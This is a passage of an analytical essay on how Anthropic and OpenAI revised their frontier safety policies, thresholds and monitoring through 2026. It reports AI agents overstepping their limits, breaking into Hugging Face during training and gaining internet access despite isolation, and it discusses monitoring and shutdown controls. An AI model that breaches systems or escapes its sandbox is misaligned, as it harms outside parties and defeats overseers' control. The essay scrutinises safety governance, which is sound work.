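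Even an honest correction can turn a failure into a pass. Suppose a developer had decided to apply stronger safeguards to any model with a horizon above five hours. Opus 4.5 was over that limit in January, at 5 hours 20 minutes. If the correction lowered its estimate by 10%, to 4 hours 48 minutes, the rule would no longer require the stronger safeguards. The developer would have to ask whether its reasons for choosing five hours still held on the corrected scale, or whether the limit should fall too.

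### Anthropic's early revisions

In September 2023, Anthropic promised in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. When Anthropic replaced that version in October 2024, it also published a list of the ways it had failed to follow the old one.

One failure was that Anthropic finished its latest evaluations three days after the required three-month interval. The breach was trivial, but Anthropic responded with a much larger change, extending the interval to six months. It reasoned that rushed testing leads to weak elicitation, which is true of any model. But a longer interval also gives models more time to improve between tests. If the length of task they can manage doubles every four months, it grows about 1.7-fold in three months and 2.8-fold in six.

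Anthropic had also replaced the placeholder tasks in its autonomy test, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring it to change the policy first. It thought the new tasks better measured the same ability, which was to do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. That is plausible, and running the same model on both sets would have shown whether the new tasks were also less likely to raise an alarm.

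The third admission was more serious because it concerned a flaw that lowers scores. Some evaluations had left out basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. If a model solves a dangerous task on 20% of single attempts, and the attempts are independent, then at least one of ten attempts will succeed 89% of the time. Anthropic judged that the risk of a substantial underestimate was low and began tracking such gaps systematically.

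Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the list. But it concluded from breaking its rules that it should make them more flexible, as well as track compliance better. The new version also changed the threshold for models that can copy themselves and adapt. That threshold became a "checkpoint", so reaching it would lead to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards but would no longer automatically trigger higher safety standards.

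The revision with the worst timing was to a footnote. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in its ASL-3 safeguards, which had explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised. The new wording excluded all sophisticated insiders and anyone a state had compromised. Anthropic activated the safeguards eight days later, so when it made the change its staff probably knew how hard the old standard would be to meet. Few companies could stop a skilled employee determined to steal a model, so the exclusion may be reasonable. But the change benefited Anthropic at a convenient moment, and the company could have defended it better by saying what progress in security would bring insiders back into scope.

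### Dropping the promise to pause

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. It replaced its promise to pause unilaterally with the weaker commitments about competitors described earlier, and added regular Risk Reports and a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, careless ones would set the pace of development.

Critics called this a broken commitment. They said Anthropic's employees had repeatedly described the policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. They argued that if the promise had always depended on what competitors did, the company should have said so from the beginning. Some added that a commitment means little if the company can drop it when it becomes difficult to keep.

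Holden Karnofsky, who helped devise such policies in 2023 and later worked on Anthropic's, replied that people should expect the first version of a new kind of policy to change dramatically, and that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He had hoped such policies would push companies to improve their safeguards and give lawmakers practices to copy. Early proposals also had escape clauses in case careless developers rushed ahead. But he wished the first version hadn't given such a strong impression of a unilateral promise.

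His other argument was that the promise was doing harm. At higher capability levels it seemed to require security against state-backed attackers, which he thought Anthropic couldn't achieve in time without pausing, perhaps for years. That put staff under pressure to find that models were below the thresholds. He also thought a company that paused alone would look deluded, and that its rivals would find it easier to raise money and recruit.

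His strongest argument is about pressure on findings, but Anthropic could have reduced that pressure by letting outsiders make the finding while keeping the consequence. The escape clauses only partly answer the charge. Under those proposals, a developer that used an escape clause had to say openly that it was doing so and that its development was no longer safe. Anthropic's new policy keeps part of this requirement, since the company must acknowledge significant risk in its Risk Reports, but going ahead is no longer an exception to a promise.

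The collective-action argument also depends on how much a company loses by slowing down. thezvi points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic's Dario Amodei accepts that a company can set an example to the industry while in second place. If so, falling slightly behind would not end Anthropic's influence, though a pause of several years might.

Anthropic made the change before it had found that any model had reached a level that would have forced it to pause, so the timing is less suspect than it could have been. But its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of reaching such a level within two years, and the company clearly gained from the change.

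Within nine months of the revision, the old and new policies probably required different things of Anthropic. The 2025 policy had a threshold for a dramatic acceleration of AI research, which called for stronger safeguards than ASL-3. In November 2026 Anthropic declared a similar threshold met. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*, a Romanian news report, says that a company filing eight days earlier had warned only that Anthropic was approaching the threshold. Under the 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to put those stronger safeguards in place or stop, but under the current one it chose how to respond.

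HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reports that Anthropic postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next models by at least six weeks, from November to January. Amodei said no incident or specific concern had prompted the delay. He wanted better protection for the models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and higher alignment standards before training began. Anthropic moved dozens of employees from building models to work on security, monitoring and safeguards, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January.

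Anthropic can still slow down without a promise that forces it to. The delay doesn't seem to have frightened investors, since the company's shares rose 8% on the news, though other things may have helped. This is some evidence against Karnofsky's worry about acting alone, but only for a delay of weeks.

Anthropic has not said what would make it restore the old promise. Karnofsky thinks a unilateral pause could be right in some circumstances, but doubts that anyone can specify them well enough in advance to commit to them. A new policy may fill part of the gap. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that Anthropic plans a framework that covers the speed of AI development as well as safeguards for individual models. Pretraining is due to start the same month. If the framework comes out first, outsiders can judge the training against a rule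 Anthropic wrote beforehand.

### The biological threshold and other changes in 2026

Anthropic revised the policy three more times by the end of May. In April it clarified that its threshold for automated research meant a doubling in the overall rate of AI progress, not in researchers' productivity. Productivity would probably double first, so this reading makes the threshold harder to reach, which suits the company. But seven months later Anthropic declared the threshold met, even on this stricter reading. It is unlikely to have done that so soon if it had wanted the wording only to avoid meeting the threshold. The declaration would be stronger evidence if meeting the threshold still triggered an automatic pause.

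A second revision in April took some control away from the company's executives by letting the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers.

The 26 May change to the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons is harder to judge. According to Anthropic's public summary, the new threshold is meant "to better track the threat model of concern", which could justify almost any change in either direction. The timing is also hard to interpret, because by late May the company was probably already testing the models it would release that summer.

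The wording of a threshold can change whether a model crosses it. In March 2025 Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially improve what a state weapons programme with moderate resources could develop. The present threshold for new weapons is whether a model could replace the scarce experts such work needs. If a programme already employs ten of these experts and a model doubles their speed, the model has probably crossed the 2025 threshold. It may fall short of the present one because it has replaced nobody.

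Anthropic has since used the current threshold for some close decisions, such as its uncertain finding in September that Mythos 5.1 fell short of CB-2. Outsiders can study the May revision because Anthropic publishes marked-up copies of its revisions, and its August Risk Report has a section on this one. The most useful evidence would be two findings on the same model, one under the old wording and one under the new. If the two findings matched, the dispute over the revision would matter much less.

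Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* already makes this kind of comparison easier for the company's safety goals, because it archives those that have been completed or changed, with their original wording and dates. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal of building, by January 2027, an internal method for finding jailbreaks that was at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. It said it was only moderately confident of succeeding. In October it reported that it had met the goal, after comparing an automated system with bounties run between April and September. Anthropic judged its own success, but readers can check the claim against the target it set eight months earlier.

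### OpenAI's changes after July 2026

OpenAI made its rules stricter after its agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so there is less reason to suspect that it changed them to release a model. But a company can also write a rule that prevents a repeat of the last accident and little else. To judge the new rules, it helps to know what the earlier standards failed to test.

The main omission was the safety of testing. OpenAI's 2025 framework mostly reserved safeguards during development for models at the Critical threshold. It focused on using evaluations to find out how dangerous a model was, and much less on the danger of running them. During an evaluation, a capable model has tools and a difficult goal, and a mistake can affect people outside the company.

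OpenAI's monitoring had a similar gap. OpenAI said in August that it had concentrated on internal deployments and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs because it considered them the riskiest. It had not monitored every training run or every other use of a model with tools. That focus was reasonable, but a company that monitors only where it expects trouble will be slow to learn if its expectations are wrong.

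The new rules cover much more. OpenAI now requires stronger isolation wherever it runs model-written code. It monitors all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has also built a "Control Room" that can stop a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the system that runs the models, so it works even if a research team hasn't written its own shutdown mechanism.

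These changes are expensive. OpenAI estimates that monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors, so monitoring $500 million of computing would cost about $100 million. The reasons for the changes also apply beyond OpenAI. The UK AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) argues that progress has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that risks emerge during development.

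OpenAI also tested its new monitoring on the July case. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when the company replayed the recorded activity, the system alerted the security team more than 30 hours before the point at which the agents had breached Hugging Face. This is encouraging, but OpenAI already knew what had happened when it designed the system, and by Lakatos's standard, success on a known case counts for less than success on a new one.

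A new case came on 20 September, when the model in training gained limited access to the internet. The monitoring flagged the problem within 15 minutes, and a person started reviewing the alert three minutes later, so the monitoring worked on an incident that OpenAI hadn't designed it around. But the isolation failed. A month earlier, OpenAI had described controls meant to stop a single compromise from opening a way to the internet. It said it was still introducing them, which may explain the failure, but it let the training go ahead in the meantime.

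OpenAI's timing was worse with the framework itself. On 18 August it said it needed a broader approach than the framework provided, and promised to develop the framework further. It released GPT-6 Astra about two weeks later, apparently without a new version, so outsiders couldn't judge that release against a full standard for Critical models that OpenAI had written before it knew the results.

The company also had reasons to look strict. ITPro describes the outside assessments that OpenAI announced in November as a response to political pressure, and California's attorney general was by then accusing it of putting growth before safety. Rules adopted under pressure can still be good, but OpenAI may be tempted to weaken them when the pressure eases and monitoring starts to look expensive. It could say now what evidence would justify monitoring less, such as a year in which a cheaper system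 caught every planted attempt that the full one caught. It could also promise to test any replacement on the records from July and September and publish the results before switching.
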